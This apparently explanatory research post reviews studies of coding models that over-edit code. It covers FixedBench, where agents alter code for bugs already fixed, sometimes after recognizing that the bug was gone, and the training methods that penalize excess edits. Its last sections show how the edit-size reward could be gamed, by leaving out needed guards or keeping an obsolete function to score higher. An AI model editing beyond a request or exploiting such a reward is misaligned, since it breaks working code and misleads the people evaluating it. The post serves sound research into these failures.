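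Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines cut it from 0.123 to 0.024, and the pass rate stayed at about 79%.

The clause describes what the user wants but contains no facts about the program, so the model can't have learned from it that `order` is never null, for example. The model may have taken the word "complete" in the ordinary request as a reason to make additions, so some of the original excess could be a misreading of the request. Limits stated by the user also had large effects in ParanoiaEval.

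### Bug reports for bugs that are gone

A more extreme test is to ask an agent to fix a bug that has already been fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built FixedBench from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks by applying the developers' fix before the agent started. The agent received the original bug report and should have left the code unchanged, though it could add tests or comments. Depending on the model, agents changed the code anyway in 35–65% of tasks.

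The study varied both the instructions and how easily agents could find the evidence. In the easy version, the project's history showed the fix as the latest change, and the tests were ready to run. In the hard version, the history was missing and agents had to install the required packages themselves. The table shows how often two models correctly left the code alone:

| Model and instruction | Evidence easy to find | Evidence hard to find |
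|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to make no changes if the bug is gone | 80.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told to make no changes if the bug is gone | 88.5% | 85.0% |

With only the bug report, the share of tasks in which Sonnet 4.6 made needless changes was 15 percentage points higher when the evidence was hard to find. But both models did better with the instruction and hard-to-find evidence than with easy-to-find evidence and no instruction.

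That instruction also told agents to try to reproduce the bug first. Asking for this alone made no difference to Sonnet 4.6, which left the code unchanged in 65.5% of tasks, and made GPT-5.4 mini do worse. This may be because Sonnet 4.6 sometimes edited the code even though it recognized that the bug was gone. According to a language model that labeled the session records, Sonnet 4.6 recognized this in 79.5% of runs when told only to reproduce the bug, and in 81.0% when also told that it could stop there. Yet without permission to stop, it left the code unchanged 15 percentage points less often. If the labels are right, it recognized that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway in at least 14% of those runs.

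In the runs with only a bug report, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 had recognized that the bug was gone in only about a quarter of the cases where it made a needless change. Most of those changes could have happened because the model didn't check, which is closer to the limited-view explanation. The labels have a precision of about 80%, so these shares are rough.

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute agents' unnecessary edits to reinforcement learning on tasks that always need a change. An agent trained that way would never have earned a reward for leaving the code alone. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't train a model to test it.

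### Standing instructions

A company can put similar advice into every session. Anthropic's prompting guide warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Its sample instruction says that a simple feature "doesn't need extra configurability", which would rule out the shop's `include_shipping` setting. The guide gives no figures for how well this works.

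Under the ordinary request, Opus 4.6 also had the lowest excess of any model Zhu and colleagues tested. These findings are compatible if the habit depends on the task, since a request for a new feature leaves much more room for extra files and settings than a one-character repair.

Anthropic has since moved away from long lists of rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old prohibitions had been wrong for particular jobs, such as a ban on long comments when the code was very complex. In the new prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to write code that reads like the code around it.

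I expect the rule of matching the surrounding code to help with guards in a file that has few of them, but to do harm in a file already full of null checks, where matching means adding more. Evaluations that only check whether code works wouldn't show the difference.

It is unclear how much prohibitions still help the newest models. According to notes by the software developer Willison, Anthropic's Claude Code team thinks lists of things not to do can make these models' results worse. But *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* (2026), an unofficial summary, still recommends one, because Fable 5 may do unnecessary cleanup at high effort settings.

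### Four ways to train the habit out

An instruction has to be there every time, whereas training could change the default. Zhu and colleagues tried four methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 4,141 programs with planted faults:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns to reproduce the reference fixes.
- **Rejection-sampled fine-tuning:** the model writes eight repairs for each program and trains on the three smallest that pass.
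- **Preference training:** the model learns to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest one. The method is direct preference optimization, or DPO.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model makes 16 attempts at each program and learns from their scores.

In the last method, a failed attempt scores −0.2 and a passing one scores

r = 0.1 − excess

Applied to the shop's function, this gives:

| Repair | Excess | Score |
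|---|---|---|
| Corrected operator only | 0 | 0.10 |
| Corrected operator and null check | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Corrected operator, null check and `try`/`except` | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| Failed repair | Not counted | −0.20 |

Any passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failure. In a function this short, the null check and the exception handler together are enough to push the excess above 0.3.

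The researchers tested each trained model on the kinds of fault it had trained on and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, to see whether the model had lost other abilities. Before training, the model scored 32.6% on this benchmark.

| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | Change on LiveCodeBench |
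|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to undo the particular faults it had seen. Its excess on new faults was tiny, but that figure covers only the repairs that passed, which were fewer than half. Reinforcement learning produced about as many successful repairs as preference training, with roughly half the excess, and was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. Cutting its attempts from 16 to eight, to match the other sampling methods, didn't remove this advantage.

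A small adapter (a limited set of extra weights added to the model) nearly reproduced the result, with an excess of 0.051 and 79.7% of repairs passing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that making small edits is more a stylistic preference than a new skill, which seems right to me.

The preference also carried over to real bugs in Java, although the training used only Python. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in open-source Java projects, the 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. But the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training, so the edit sizes come from a small set of successful fixes.

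*CROCODIL* (2026) uses a similar reward to reduce excessive edits while keeping code correct. It builds tasks from Rust pull requests and examines whether a model edits more when another model wrote the code. If so, part of over-editing would be a model replacing someone else's style with its own, which neither missing files nor trying to prevent crashes would explain.

### A lever is not necessarily the cause

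The most useful comparison for the reward explanation comes from Zhu and colleagues, who changed only the reward. When they rewarded the model for correctness alone, its excess editing on new faults was 0.189 and it passed 73.5% of the tasks. When they also penalized extra edits, excess editing fell to 0.050, added complexity fell from 0.677 to 0.185, and the pass rate rose to 78.2%. The model saw the same amount of code in both cases, so changing the reward was enough to reduce over-editing by about three-quarters.

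The fact that a penalty on large edits reduces over-editing doesn't show that a reward created the habit. The penalty would also suppress a habit that the model had copied from human code, or one that began as a sensible response to missing information. Similarly, the preservation clause reduced over-editing, but this doesn't show that models over-edit because their original training lacked that clause.

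If training for correctness alone made the model's edits larger, that would be direct evidence for the reward explanation. The same experiment can't show this because its comparison of rewards doesn't include the untrained model. The untrained model's excess was 0.089 in a different test, with one fault per program, so comparing that figure with the trained model's can't settle the question.

These repairs also differ from a coding agent's work. The trained model was small, the functions were short, and the model never had to search a repository. Excess edits include rewritten calculations as well as guards, and the study doesn't report how many guards remained after training. I would still expect a similar penalty to reduce redundant guards in larger agents, because each guard adds tokens. I am much less certain that it would leave the useful guards alone.

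### When the extra code is needed

The reference fix passed every test in these training tasks, so a model never needed to add further guards to pass. That may not hold in real projects. If the shop's function started receiving orders from a supplier's unreliable service, a null check might be essential, but a penalty based on a reference without that check would still count against adding it.

The benchmark includes some guards that the code needs. About 23% of its planted faults were damaged edge-case checks, and training used the same kinds of fault. Restoring such a check is part of the reference fix, so the model isn't penalized for it. The pass rates after reinforcement learning suggest that the model didn't simply stop writing guards, but there are no separate results for these faults after training.

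The size of the penalty is concerning. In a 110-token function, about average for the benchmark, the null check and exception handler from the shop example would give an excess of 0.11 and a score of about −0.01. Suppose these additions guaranteed a pass, while the plain fix passed with probability a. The plain fix would score 0.1a − 0.2(1 − a), or 0.3a − 0.2, on average, which is higher than −0.01 whenever a is above about 63%. An agent could therefore do best under this reward by leaving out a guard that prevented failure in a third of cases.

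Those additions lowered the score by 37% of the difference between a failure and a perfect score. In the earlier calculation, a 5% penalty on extra code was already enough to discourage useful hedges.

There is some evidence of this trade-off. With one fault per program in both training and testing, preference training cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.013, but the pass rate fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. Reinforcement learning reached an excess of 0.024 with a pass rate of 75.3%, so training can make edits smaller without causing more failures. The study doesn't report whether missing guards caused the failures under preference training.

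Instructions that prevent needless edits carry a similar risk of preventing needed ones. Gloaguen and colleagues ran another 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already tried to fix the bug and failed. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks. When told to make no changes if the bug was gone, it did so in 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Presumably, the agents couldn't reliably tell a complete fix from a partial one.

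A small patch can also be the wrong design. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026), a user complains that Claude Code often looks for the smallest patch that satisfies the tests instead of reconsidering the design. This is one person's experience, but rewarding small edits would encourage this habit.

Such a reward could even encourage a model to preserve old interfaces. Suppose the shop wants to remove an old function that takes up 30 tokens of a 200-token file. The reference deletes it, but the model leaves it in place and makes all the other changes. The model has edited less than the reference, so its excess is −0.15. As the formula is written, the model would score 0.25 if the tests passed, and the reference would score 0.10. This didn't matter much for repairs to a single short function, where there was rarely anything to delete. For larger jobs, it would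 be safer to penalize the distance between the model's version and the reference, d(M, G), because leaving the old function in place would then lower the score.
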